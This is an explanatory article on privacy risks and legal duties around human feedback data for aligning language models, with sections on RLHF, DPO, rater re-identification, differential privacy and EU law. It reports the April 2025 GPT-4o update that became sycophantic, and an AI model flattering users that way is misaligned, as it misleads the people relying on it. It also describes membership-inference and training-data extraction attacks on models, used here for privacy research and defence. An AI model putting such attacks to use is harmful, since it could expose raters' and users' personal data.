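# Privacy obligations and the human feedback used to align AI models

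## What is human feedback data, and whose is it?

Human feedback data consists of the ratings, comparisons, corrections and comments that AI developers collect from people to train or test a model's behaviour. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, first learns to predict text from a large amount of writing. This alone does not make it follow instructions or refuse to help with crimes, so developers show people its answers, ask which they prefer, and train the model on their responses. These people, called raters, may be paid workers, chatbot users or survey respondents.

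A rating usually comes with the text being rated, often with an account or worker number, and sometimes with the rater's age, religion or a paragraph of their opinions. Much of this is legally personal data, so the law restricts what a developer may collect and how long it may keep it. Engineers can also use a mathematical technique called differential privacy to limit what a trained model reveals about any one contributor. Both the legal restrictions and differential privacy can make it harder to learn what people want.

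### From one choice to a finished model

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reproduces part of the written guidance that Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gave to the paid workers who helped train an early assistant. In one example from the guidance, a person who has a cat has just got a dog and wants to know how to introduce them. Suppose the model offers two answers. Answer A advises a slow, supervised introduction with a safe place for each animal. Answer B gives similar advice but credits it to the model's fictional son Cody, described as good with animals. The worker picks A. The question, the two answers and the label "A" make one preference pair.

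Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses many such pairs to change a model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Contractors first wrote sample answers, and OpenAI trained the model to imitate them. Contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, so each ranking produced 6 to 36 pairs. OpenAI used those pairs to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a score predicting how much people would like the response. Finally, the main model answered about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The reward model scored these answers, and OpenAI trained the main model to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

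To fit a reward model, one needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers A to B is the logistic function of the difference between their scores, s(A) and s(B):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B))))

If A scores one point more than B, the reward model gives a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%, that a worker picks A. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of three points gives 95%. Only the gap counts, so scores of 5 and 4 give the same probability as scores of 1 and 0. Fitting the model means adjusting the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. Each pair adds a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice. With a gap of one point, the penalty is 0.31 if the worker picks A and 1.31 if the worker picks B. Picking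 B also moves the scores about 2.7 times as much. An unusual choice therefore has more influence than a predictable one, though a hundred predictable choices easily outweigh it.

Bai and colleagues found that these predictions closely matched actual choices for reward models trained on helpfulness data alone. But a 73% preference for A could mean that every rater leans mildly towards A, or that 73% of raters always want A and the other 27% always want B. These two cases look the same when each answer has only one score. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) points out that the standard method treats disagreement as noise around one fixed preference. A developer has to know something about who the raters are to find out whether the 27% have something in common.

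Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a shorter method that needs no separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the exact theoretical solution to the RLHF problem, including the drift penalty. The ideal model's probability for each response is the starting model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Rearranging this solution expresses the reward in terms of how much more likely the new model makes a response than the starting model did, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. The language model can therefore be trained directly on the pairs, by raising the probability of the preferred response relative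 to the rejected one. In tests on models of up to six billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as the older method.

In RLHF as described above, a rater's pair affects the finished model through the reward model's scores, whereas DPO directly trains the model that the public will use on the text of the pair.

### Paid raters, users and survey respondents

The fullest public accounts of paid rating are now several years old. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) reviewed the published documents of six model families from five companies and found little about who the raters are or how the companies select and train them. With recent releases, developers disclosed less about how they gather human feedback and were relying more on AI-generated judgements. InstructGPT and Anthropic's early assistant remain useful examples because their developers described the rating work in detail, and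 the two projects divided that work differently.

For InstructGPT, the rater and the author of the prompt were usually different people. About 40 contractors, hired through the freelance platform Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI, judged prompts that mostly came from OpenAI's customers, who had typed them into a test page with a notice about training. Ouyang and colleagues capped the number of prompts at 200 per user ID and put all of a customer's prompts in either the training data or the test data, so the company clearly knew which prompts came from the same customer. It also filtered personally identifiable information out of the training prompts. Customers who paste in an email or ask for help with a colleague include information about other people, who haven't agreed to this. Besides ranking answers, the contractors rated overall quality from 1 to 7 and ticked boxes for whether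 an answer, for example, gave harmful advice or denigrated a protected class. Someone who had enough of a contractor's ratings could learn a fair amount about that contractor.

At Anthropic, the workers wrote prompts on any topic they liked and chose between two replies at each turn. Their choices became HH-RLHF, a public dataset of about 161,000 comparisons, where "HH" stands for "helpful and harmless". Bai and colleagues count about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. In the harmlessness task, workers tried to provoke the model and marked the worse answer. The interface let workers show how strong a preference was, but the researchers dropped the weakest preferences and treated the rest as equal, so the training data contained only the text and the workers' choices.

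The paper describes the people who made the choices in more detail than one might expect, though only in aggregate. Most were US-based workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk with the platform's "Masters" qualification, and others came through Upwork. When the researchers looked for their most prolific workers, they found that roughly 20 accounted for about 80% of the data. If that share held for the whole dataset, each of the 20 supplied about 6,500 comparisons on average. Anthropic talked to its regular workers daily on Slack, so they were hardly anonymous to the company. Yet it ran its demographics survey anonymously and collected no identifying details with the answers. That protected the workers, but it also means that nobody can use the survey to check whether, for instance, older workers preferred different answers from younger ones. This gap matters because Anthropic's own researchers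 agreed with the workers' choices only about 63% of the time.

A choice recorded on its own can also mislead. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read 4,200 of the responses that count as the harmless option in HH-RLHF, a dataset used to train more than 200 models. They judged about 44% harmful, and preferred only because the alternative was worse. Another 44% or so were harmless because the model had failed, for example by writing nonsense. They also found that words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmlessness prompts than in the helpfulness ones, so the text touches on religion and ethnicity even where it gives no facts about the worker who typed it.

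Outside researchers generally get less data than the employer holds. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, the datasets available to outsiders typically include the prompt, the responses and the label, often a time, and only sometimes a rater ID.

Users who press thumbs up or thumbs down wrote the prompt because they wanted the answer, and they rate it as an afterthought. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company added these ratings as an additional reward signal in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more flattering, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. The company thought that several changes had together caused the problem, and that user feedback had probably made it worse because users sometimes favour answers that agree with them.

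OpenAI did not say in that account what it stores with each thumbs-up or thumbs-down. But a thumbs-down is of little use for training without the answer it refers to, and the answer often makes no sense without the conversation before it. A service with accounts can also store the user's identity and the time, and its retention rules determine how long it keeps all this. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) gives an example of what such a conversation may contain. A 35-year-old software engineer in the San Francisco Bay Area, diagnosed two years earlier with early-onset Parkinson's disease, asks about switching from a named drug to another type. The message doesn't include the user's name, but the age, job, region and rare diagnosis could still be enough to identify the writer. It also mentions the user's neurologist.

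Researchers deliberately ask survey respondents about themselves. The PRISM survey covered 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers across 75 countries, who rated models' replies to prompts they had written themselves and described in a few sentences how an AI should behave. The supplement to *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) has separate appendices on informed consent and on participants' ethnicity, religion and gender, where they come from, and how they use language models. These personal details, which HH-RLHF lacks, could identify a respondent, and the free text adds to the risk if someone mentions an illness or a relative.

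Many respondents in this third group are also paid, so pay does not distinguish them. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) recruited 3,603 workers in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India through a commercial labelling platform. Their instructions told them to follow their own opinion instead of the rubric a conventional job would have given them. Half of them made 67 comparisons or more, so the data records many opinions from each of these people. For its CoVal dataset, OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people from 19 countries to rank answers to synthetic prompts. Using prompts that respondents did not write removes the risk that they tell the model about their own lives. But the respondents also proposed and rated criteria for a good answer, and on contested topics such criteria can come close to a statement of belief.

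### When feedback is personal data

The standard definitions of three legal terms that recur in this subject come from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Personal data is any information relating to a living person who can be identified, directly or indirectly. A controller is the person or organisation that decides, alone or with others, why and how to process personal data. Pseudonymised data is personal data that nobody can tie to a particular person without additional information, which the holder keeps separate and protected.

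Ratings stored under a worker number instead of a name are pseudonymised, but they are still personal data to a developer that also holds the list of names. A developer that decides what to collect and what to train on will normally be a controller, even if a labelling company recruits the workers. One record can relate to several people. An InstructGPT comparison, for example, might concern the contractor who ranked the answers, the customer who wrote the prompt and a colleague the customer complained about, each with a separate interest in it.

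Differential privacy (DP) comes at the matter from the other end. It limits what somebody can infer from the result of a computation, here a trained model. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in a single entry. Let M be a training procedure with some randomness in it, and O any set of possible results, such as all the models that would give a certain answer to a certain question. M is differentially private with parameters ε and δ if, for every such pair of datasets and every O,

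Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

Adding or changing one entry can't make any result much more likely than it was before. The privacy budget, ε, limits the increase, and a smaller ε gives stronger privacy. At ε = 0.1, the probability can rise by a factor of about 1.1. At ε = 1, it can rise by a factor of 2.7, so a result that had a 1% chance without someone's rating has at most about a 2.7% chance with it. At ε = 3, the factor is 20. The other number, δ, is a small allowance for results that break the limit. If δ is zero, there are no exceptions.

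The guarantee does not hide what is true of the pool as a whole. If nearly everyone dislikes invented sons called Cody, the model may learn that preference and reveal it in its output. A private training run also does not delete the original ratings from the developer's servers.

How much protection a rater gets depends on what counts as one entry, and researchers disagree about that. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, protect only the rater's choice. They argue that prompts and responses are typically public or machine-written, while a preference on a political question can expose the rater's beliefs. Cho and Sun want to protect the whole record, because in their Parkinson's example the prompt is sensitive too. Hiding only the choice makes sense for a contractor comparing summaries of public Reddit posts, but it would do very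 little for the engineer with Parkinson's. For someone who has made thousands of comparisons, a limit on what one record reveals is also much weaker than a limit on what all of them reveal together.

People who work on alignment mostly want to record more about raters. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed the 1,500 written answers in PRISM. Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49% of respondents, while less than a quarter asked for any other single value. People also meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted unpopular views aired. A choice between two responses doesn't record these differences or how strongly the rater felt. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that stress during the work shifts what raters reward. Testing this hypothesis directly would require records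 of raters' workload, breaks and earlier exposure to upsetting material.

A developer who wants to align a model with people wants to know who prefers what, and why. Privacy rules limit how developers can collect and use that information. How much of it can a developer do without before the model serves people worse, and are people with uncommon views affected first?

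## What can feedback data or a trained model reveal about a person?

Someone who wants to learn about a rater can read the feedback dataset, match a pattern of choices to a known person, or examine a model trained on the data. Reading the dataset requires only a copy of it. Matching also requires some outside knowledge of what the person chose, and most attacks on models require the text of the feedback. Some attacks on models have strikingly high success rates, but it is easier to get information from the dataset.

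### Reading the dataset

Some datasets state people's traits directly. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, count 77 fields of information about each user in PRISM and 28 in Community Alignment, the dataset that *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* introduced. A reader can learn a respondent's religion from a column headed "religion" without any attack, although the respondent's name is missing.

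Raters' choices can also reveal traits that the file does not list. If a prompt asks whether abortion should be legal, or how to explain same-sex marriage to a child, the answer a rater prefers is some evidence of their political, religious or sexual identity, and EU law gives such data special protection. The evidence is weaker if the rater was following an employer's rubric, and stronger if they were told to follow their own opinion, as in Community Alignment.

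A single choice usually reveals little about a rater. In a hypothetical pool of raters, 20% belong to a certain religious group, and 80% of the group but only 40% of everyone else prefer answer A. A rater who picks A has a 33% chance of belonging to the group, up from 20%. If the same rater makes five independent choices of this kind, all in the direction typical of the group, the probability rises to 89%.

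### A series of choices as a fingerprint

A long enough series can also single out one person. The classic demonstration used about 100 million film ratings from some 480,000 subscribers, which Netflix published without names in 2006 for a contest to improve its recommendations. In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Sparse Datasets*, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov (2008) asked how much an attacker would need to know about a subscriber to find that person's record. Eight ratings were enough to pick out 99% of records, even if two of the eight were wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. For 68% of records, two ratings with dates accurate to three days were enough. The researchers compared the Netflix data with public reviews by a few dozen users of the film site IMDb and found two very strong matches. A match exposed everything else the person had rated on Netflix, including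 films that hinted at political or religious views.

The attack works because few people watch the same set of films, especially when some are obscure. Feedback data can be just as distinctive. Based on Verhoeven and colleagues' counts, PRISM users rated answers at an average of about 19 points in their conversations, and users in the English-language subset of Community Alignment that Verhoeven and colleagues used did so at about 59. Even if everyone answered the same questions, 20 independent choices between two equally popular answers would allow about a million patterns, far more than the 1,500 people in PRISM. PRISM's respondents also wrote their own prompts, so the text alone distinguishes their records.

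An attacker would usually have no equivalent of IMDb, where people post film reviews under their own names, because hardly anyone publishes which of two chatbot answers they preferred. The attacker would need a screenshot, a shared conversation, a colleague's memory or another dataset with the same worker numbers. Recognizing a rater by their pattern of choices also depends on a rater ID that links those choices. HH-RLHF contains only text and choices, so it has no such ID, although a worker's writing style or repeated personal details might provide a link. Removing the ID is therefore good protection against this attack, but it also prevents researchers from finding out whether the same people disagree with the majority each time.

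### Testing whether a model was trained on a pair

A developer can keep the dataset secret and still release a model trained on it. Membership inference is an attempt to work out from such a model whether a particular record was in its training data. *Exposing Privacy Gaps* (Feng, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) introduces PREMIA, a version designed for preference pairs.

The attacker starts with a prompt x, a preferred response y₁ and a rejected response y₂. Next, the attacker calculates how probable each response is under the aligned model, and again under a reference model, ideally the same model before alignment. Dividing one probability by the other shows how much alignment changed the model's tendency to give that response. The attacker then subtracts the ratio for the rejected response from the ratio for the preferred one:

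score = P_aligned(y₁ | x) / P_reference(y₁ | x) − P_aligned(y₂ | x) / P_reference(y₂ | x)

If alignment doubled the probability of the plain answer to the question about introducing a dog to a cat, and halved the probability of the answer with the fictional son, the score is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the attacker concludes that the pair was in the training data. This conclusion can be wrong, because similar pairs from outside the training data may also score high if the model has learned to avoid fictional sons in general.

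A lower threshold catches more of the training pairs but also wrongly flags more outside pairs. Researchers therefore often report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen training pair scores higher than a randomly chosen outside pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

Feng and colleagues tested models of up to seven billion parameters on two datasets. One contained questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and the preferred answer was the one with more votes. The other contained film reviews from IMDb, and the preferred text was the more positive one. They aligned some models with DPO and others with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm widely used for RLHF. The table gives the AUROC for whole preference pairs.

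| Model | Stack Exchange, DPO | Stack Exchange, PPO | IMDb, DPO | IMDb, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Open-LLaMA 7B | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.51 |

With PPO, the attack did little better than guessing, probably because only DPO trains the finished model directly on the pairs. PPO's extra protection did not seem to make the model worse. On Stack Exchange, the PPO version of Mistral 7B got a higher average reward than the DPO version, though PPO directly optimises reward. The larger models leaked little on IMDb even with DPO, probably because the task was easy. Mistral 7B distinguished preferred reviews from rejected ones more than 90% of the time after a fifth of one pass through the data, so memorising individual pairs would have helped little.

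These models are now old and small, and the test has a common weakness. If the training pairs differ in style or topic from the outside pairs, an attack can succeed by detecting that difference. *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a more careful set-up for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. It matches the sources of the two groups where possible, and counts a pair as training data only if the training run used it. The score uses the average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word), so that answers do not dominate because of their length.

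Jiang and colleagues tested whether an attacker could learn something more private about a rater, namely which of two responses the rater preferred. The attacker already has the prompt and both responses, and picks the response whose probability rose more during alignment. Many such guesses would be right even for pairs outside the training data, since a well-aligned model has learned what people generally like. Jiang and colleagues therefore measured how much alignment improved the guesses on training pairs, then subtracted the improvement on unseen pairs. With ordinary DPO, the difference across three datasets was 7 to 10 percentage points, or 7 to 10 more correct labels per 100 training pairs than general learning could explain. The researchers present this as a simple check, so a better attack might recover more.

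### Getting the text back

An extraction attack is more ambitious. The attacker tries to get the model to produce its training data, without having the full text beforehand.

In *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) followed training examples through each stage of RLHF. They worked mainly with a small Google code-completion model. In about 1,500 examples, they planted invented file paths that looked personal, such as one with a person's name and a project folder, and labelled these completions as good. After training, they gave the model the beginning of an example and checked whether it produced the rest. They counted an example as memorised only if the copy was nearly exact and a control model trained without the data did not also produce it.

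Memorisation depended heavily on the training stage in which the data was used. Examples memorised during the initial fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate text, usually stayed memorised after reinforcement learning. The finished model rarely memorised examples used only to train the reward model. Prompts used in the reinforcement learning stage had a small risk of being memorised, which depended on the training settings. If chat models behave the same way, the contractors who wrote sample answers for InstructGPT were more exposed than those who only ranked answers. Pappu and colleagues also tested a method closely related to DPO and found more memorisation than with RLHF. This fits Feng and colleagues' result, though the two groups measured different things.

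Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, started with even less. They prompted OLMo 2 13B, a model with public training data, using only the markers that chat models learn to recognise during alignment as the start of a user's turn. They did this a million times, and the model wrote both the user's question and an answer. They then searched for the closest match to each output among the 939,000 examples used for the model's initial fine-tuning. Many outputs were near copies. One maths question had the same wording and correct answer as a training example but different wrong options, a match that an ordinary comparison of the characters would have missed. They estimate that such comparisons undercount memorised examples by at least a factor of ten.

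A near copy is useful to a competitor who wants the training data, which was the main concern of that work. For privacy, the details matter more, because a message with the right style but the wrong diagnosis would not expose the person who wrote it. The researchers could confirm each match because they had the training set, but an outsider would have a million plausible conversations and no sure way to tell which were real. The method also requires control over the markers, which people who download a model have and users of a closed chatbot normally don't.

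Both experiments recovered text (code in one, prompts and responses in the other), but neither recovered an individual's preferences. For someone who typed private information into a prompt, though, the text is the sensitive part. Whether it can be extracted may also affect the model's legal status. Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025) argue in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* that a model is itself personal data if someone can extract personal data from it. Hamburg's data protection authority disputes this.

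Reward models can also pick up traits of the people whose preferences they are trained on. Verhoeven and colleagues trained reward models on 25 selections of users and compared how well the models predicted a person's choices with and without that person's data in the training set. In Community Alignment, predictions for people with no more than a secondary education were much worse when the models had not trained on their data. The researchers conclude that the reward models memorise this trait through people's prompts and preferences. However, almost all of this group joined in a second round of recruitment, so some other difference between the rounds may be partly responsible. The result is also about a group, and working out one person's education from a reward model would be much harder.

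### From a successful attack to a harmed person

In Feng and colleagues' experiments, votes or the tone of the text determined the labels. Because no individual rater labeled any pair, even a perfect attack would have revealed only that certain text was in the training data, not anyone's opinion.

PREMIA needs the exact prompt, both responses, a suitable reference model and the aligned model's probability for each response. Anyone can calculate these probabilities for a model with downloadable weights, but an ordinary chat window does not show them. Feng and colleagues still got an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.88 on Stack Exchange with an imperfect reference model, one of a different size from the same family. With real raters, an attacker would also have to connect the pair to a person. If any of 40 contractors could have rated a pair, learning that a developer used it leaves 40 candidates. If several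 people rated the same pair, the model may reflect only what most of them preferred.

Attacks can also produce many false alarms. An attack with an AUROC of 0.93 might flag 80% of training pairs and 10% of other pairs. In an experiment where half the pairs are training data, most of the flagged pairs would be training pairs. But if only one in 100 of an attacker's candidates is a training pair, more than 92% of the flagged pairs will be false alarms.

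Live user feedback creates a different risk, because the user normally wrote the prompt. In Cho and Sun's example of a software engineer with Parkinson's disease, an attacker who has the whole message already knows the diagnosis. Membership inference would reveal only that the developer trained on the conversation, and perhaps that the engineer rated an answer. The attack is more dangerous if the attacker knows most of the message and tries different illnesses or drug names to see which version the model was most likely trained on. Extraction is more dangerous still, since it could expose the message to someone who knew nothing about it.

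Live feedback is therefore more vulnerable than paid comparisons to attacks on models, at least if the developer trains directly on the text. Paid comparisons may be more vulnerable to attacks on datasets, because researchers often publish the choices of paid raters and survey respondents, sometimes with dozens of choices and a demographic profile for each person. Companies usually don't publish users' conversations, but a leak of them would be worse than any of the attacks on models described here.

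### Does differential privacy stop the attacks?

Du, Liu and Cao (2025) tested both extraction and membership inference in *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?* They used GPT-2 and GPT-2 XL with Wikipedia and news text, so their results apply to preference data only by analogy. They protected the models with a form of differentially private training that limits each example's influence on the model and adds random noise.

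To test extraction, the researchers planted a sentence containing a secret code in the training data, repeated about 90 times. They gave the model the beginning of the sentence, had it generate 1,000 possible endings, and checked how highly the true code ranked. This resembles the attacker who tries out different illnesses. Without DP, models with all their weights retrained gave the code the highest possible rank. DP greatly reduced the risk even with a privacy budget of ε = 50, so in this test the protection in practice was much better than the formal guarantee. A budget that large makes the guarantee almost meaningless, and it is weaker still for a sentence that appears 90 times, because it covers one record at a time.

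Membership inference showed a similar pattern. The attack on GPT-2 XL had an AUROC of 0.98 when all the weights were retrained without DP, and about 0.58 with DP. Smaller privacy budgets gave little extra protection and made the models worse at predicting text. One explanation is that a little noise is enough to defeat current attacks. Better attacks may be able to exploit the additional leakage that larger budgets allow.

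Gao and Yang (2026), in *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*, tested an attack based on PREMIA on models aligned with DPO. The models used actual preference data from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations and ratings. The attack tried to distinguish 1,000 training examples from 1,000 others, and DP training did not sufficiently stop it. Against the paper's own method, the attack performed about as well as guessing. That method uses DP to learn what raters prefer, then applies these preferences to new responses to public prompts, so the final model never trains on the original conversations.

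The two results are compatible. If half the candidates are training records, a guarantee of ε = 1 (ignoring δ) limits an attacker to 73% accuracy. At ε = 8, the largest budget in Gao and Yang's experiments, the limit is 99.97%. A large budget may still stop an attack in practice, as it did for Du and colleagues, but the guarantee doesn't ensure this. The attacks also differ because Gao and Yang's attacker could use the contrast between a preferred and a rejected response, which plain text lacks.

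Jiang and colleagues tested four label-protection methods, all of which worked well against an attacker who wanted only the label. Each method reduced the attacker's advantage from between 7 and 10 points to less than 1 point at ε = 0.5, and to at most 1.2 points at ε = 1. None of these methods hides the prompt or the responses.

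## What does data protection law require of those who collect feedback?

The main privacy law for human feedback data in Europe is the GDPR, which took effect in 2018. It covers developers based in the EU and developers elsewhere that offer a service to people in the EU. A chatbot company in California has to follow it when handling data from a user in Paris, though probably not from a contractor who rates answers from home in Ohio. The GDPR and the rulings of the EU's Court of Justice are binding. Regulators publish guidance on how they expect to apply the law, but a court can disagree with it.

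### Is a rating personal data about the rater?

A rating describes an answer, but it may also be personal data about the rater. The Court of Justice considered a similar question in *Nowak* (2017), after Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed an exam and asked to see his marked script. The Court held that personal data includes opinions and assessments if their content, purpose or effect links them to a person. Nowak's answers and the examiner's comments on them were therefore personal data about Nowak, and the comments were also information about the examiner.

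A rater does much the same job as the examiner, except that a model wrote the answers. By the same reasoning, the choice relates to the rater, and perhaps also to the user who wrote the question.

The Court went further in *EDPS v SRB* (2025). The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, asked former shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank for comments. It replaced their names with codes, passed some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte, and kept the list that linked codes to names. The Court held that a personal opinion is by its nature closely linked to the person who expresses it, so there was no need to examine the content, purpose or effect of each comment. The case arose under a separate regulation for EU institutions, which defines personal data in the same way as the GDPR. After this ruling, it would be hard to argue that a rater's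 written comment is not about the rater. A bare choice of A over B also expresses an opinion, at least if the rater isn't just applying an employer's rubric.

The Court also held that pseudonymised data can remain personal data for the sender but be anonymous for a recipient that has no means it is reasonably likely to use to identify the people concerned. A file of comparisons could therefore be personal data for the labelling company that pays the workers, but not for a university that receives it with random worker numbers. The university would have a stronger case that the data is anonymous with a file like HH-RLHF, which has no rater IDs, than with one that includes a demographic profile and dozens of choices for each person.

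Sharing coded data can still create duties for the sender. The Court held that the SRB should have told people, when it collected their comments, that Deloitte might receive them, even if Deloitte could not identify the commenters. A developer that plans to give ratings to outside researchers should likewise tell the raters before they start.

### What the duties mean for a feedback record

A developer must have a specific purpose before it collects personal data, and "improving AI" is probably too vague. In its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, expects some detail about the type of model and what it should be able to do. The purpose also limits later uses. A company that collected thumbs-down ratings to find a chatbot's faulty answers has a reasonable case for using those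 ratings to train a reward model for the same chatbot, since the two purposes are close. Using the ratings to guess how its customers vote would be much harder to justify.

Under the principle of data minimisation, personal data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what the purpose requires. To train an ordinary reward model, a developer needs the preference pairs but not the raters' names or dates of birth. To check whether the model serves older people worse, it may also need the raters' ages. The EDPB accepts that developers may process personal data to avoid bias and errors, but only if they state this aim clearly as part of the purpose and could not achieve it with other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data. Minimisation therefore allows a developer to ask raters about themselves for a good reason, but not just in case the answers turn out to be useful.

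Under the GDPR's storage limitation principle, a developer may keep data in identifiable form only as long as the purpose requires, though the regulation sets no fixed number of years. Tax law may require a labelling company to keep a record of what it paid a worker, but that does not justify keeping the worker's name attached to 6,500 comparisons for the same period.

Developers must also tell the rater who is collecting the data, why and on what lawful basis, who will receive it, and how long they will keep it. A notice can do this for a contractor or a user, but the neurologist mentioned by Cho and Sun's engineer with Parkinson's disease has not seen one. A developer that gets someone's personal data from another source must normally inform that person, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The EDPB warns developers who collect data from the web that this exception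 is narrow. A chatbot company with no contact details for the neurologist has a fair argument for relying on the exception, though removing the neurologist's name before training would be safer.

The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate, but a rating can accurately record a bad choice. In *Nowak*, the Court said that a candidate cannot use the right to correct inaccurate data to change wrong answers after an exam, because the script correctly shows what the candidate wrote. A rater who regrets choosing the answer with the fictional son Cody is in a similar position.

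CNIL, the French data protection authority, has the most specific guidance on labels. CNIL's *AI* (2025) announced the guidance in July 2025, and *Annotating data* (2026) sets it out in English. It mainly concerns people whose data somebody else labels, so it applies better to users whose conversations are rated than to the contractors who rate them. Labels must be relevant to what the model is supposed to do. CNIL accepts a label as relevant if there is evidence that it improves performance, or if this is plausible enough. InstructGPT's label for harmful advice would probably pass that test, but a label for whether the user seems lonely would need a better explanation.

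A label attached to a user's data is often personal data about that user, so they can normally ask to see it, and the other data rights generally apply too. The right to take data to another service is narrower, covering only labels the user provided, and only where the lawful basis is consent or a contract. A user might therefore be able to transfer their own thumbs-down, but not a contractor's rating of the same conversation.

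CNIL's advice that labels be objective and unambiguous is awkward for RLHF, where a preference pair is useful because it records a subjective judgement. The conflict is limited, since CNIL is mostly worried about labels that describe people unfairly. A record that one rater preferred A is factual even if half the other raters preferred B. CNIL also recommends measuring how often annotators agree and logging changes to labels. A developer can do both with worker numbers in place of names, but could not easily do either after deleting all information about who rated what.

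CNIL suggests that companies selling ready-made datasets separate different kinds of annotation so that buyers can take only what they need. A seller of preference data could, for example, offer the comparisons without the raters' demographic profiles.

### Beliefs, health and other sensitive data

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing special categories of data unless an exception applies. These categories include data that reveals someone's ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs or trade union membership, and data about their health, sex life or sexual orientation. Explicit consent is the most useful exception for feedback. Others cover information that people have clearly made public themselves and some scientific research, but there is no exception for a company's legitimate interest.

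Data can fall under Article 9 even if it does not state the sensitive fact. In a 2022 case about a Lithuanian anti-corruption law, the Court of Justice held that publishing the name of an official's partner was covered because readers could deduce the official's sexual orientation from it. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court held that Article 9 applies whether or not the information is correct and whether or not the company wanted to obtain it. In 2024, it held that an online order for pharmacy-only medicine is health data even though the customer might be buying it for somebody else, because a certain degree of probability that the medicine is for the customer is enough.

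None of these cases was about AI feedback, and the Court has not said how strong an inference must be. A series of choices can be strong evidence of a rater's beliefs, even though a single choice is weak evidence. A developer that stores a rater's choices together under a worker number should probably treat them as special-category data, especially if it told raters to follow their own opinions.

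For live feedback, the text is the larger problem. In the Meta case, the Court also held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, Article 9 applies to the whole set. A thumbs-down stored with the engineer's conversation about Parkinson's disease is therefore health data. The developer needs explicit consent or another exception, or it has to filter out such conversations before using the feedback.

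Questionnaires about values often ask for special-category data directly, as PRISM did. Its open question about how an AI should behave also let people express a political or philosophical belief. Most answers, such as "cite your sources", will not reveal such a belief, but a developer can't know in advance which ones will. The obvious solution is to obtain explicit consent, which works best if respondents can skip a question and still receive full pay. Informed consent obtained for an ethics committee does not automatically meet the GDPR's conditions, which include the right to withdraw consent at any time.

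Anyone who wants to check whether a model treats religious minorities worse may need to know who belongs to one. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI systems, has an exception for this. In its original form, Article 10(5) lets providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, process special-category data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must restrict access, keep the data from other parties, document why they needed it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended.

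A general chatbot is not usually a high-risk system, so this exception was of little use for most feedback data. In May 2026, negotiators agreed to extend it to providers and operators of all AI systems and move it to a new Article 4a, according to the law firm Noerr's *Digital Omnibus* (2026). Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* (2026) reports that member states' representatives confirmed the deal on 13 May and promised to accept Parliament's position if Parliament adopted the agreed text. Parliament approved the amendments in June, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026).

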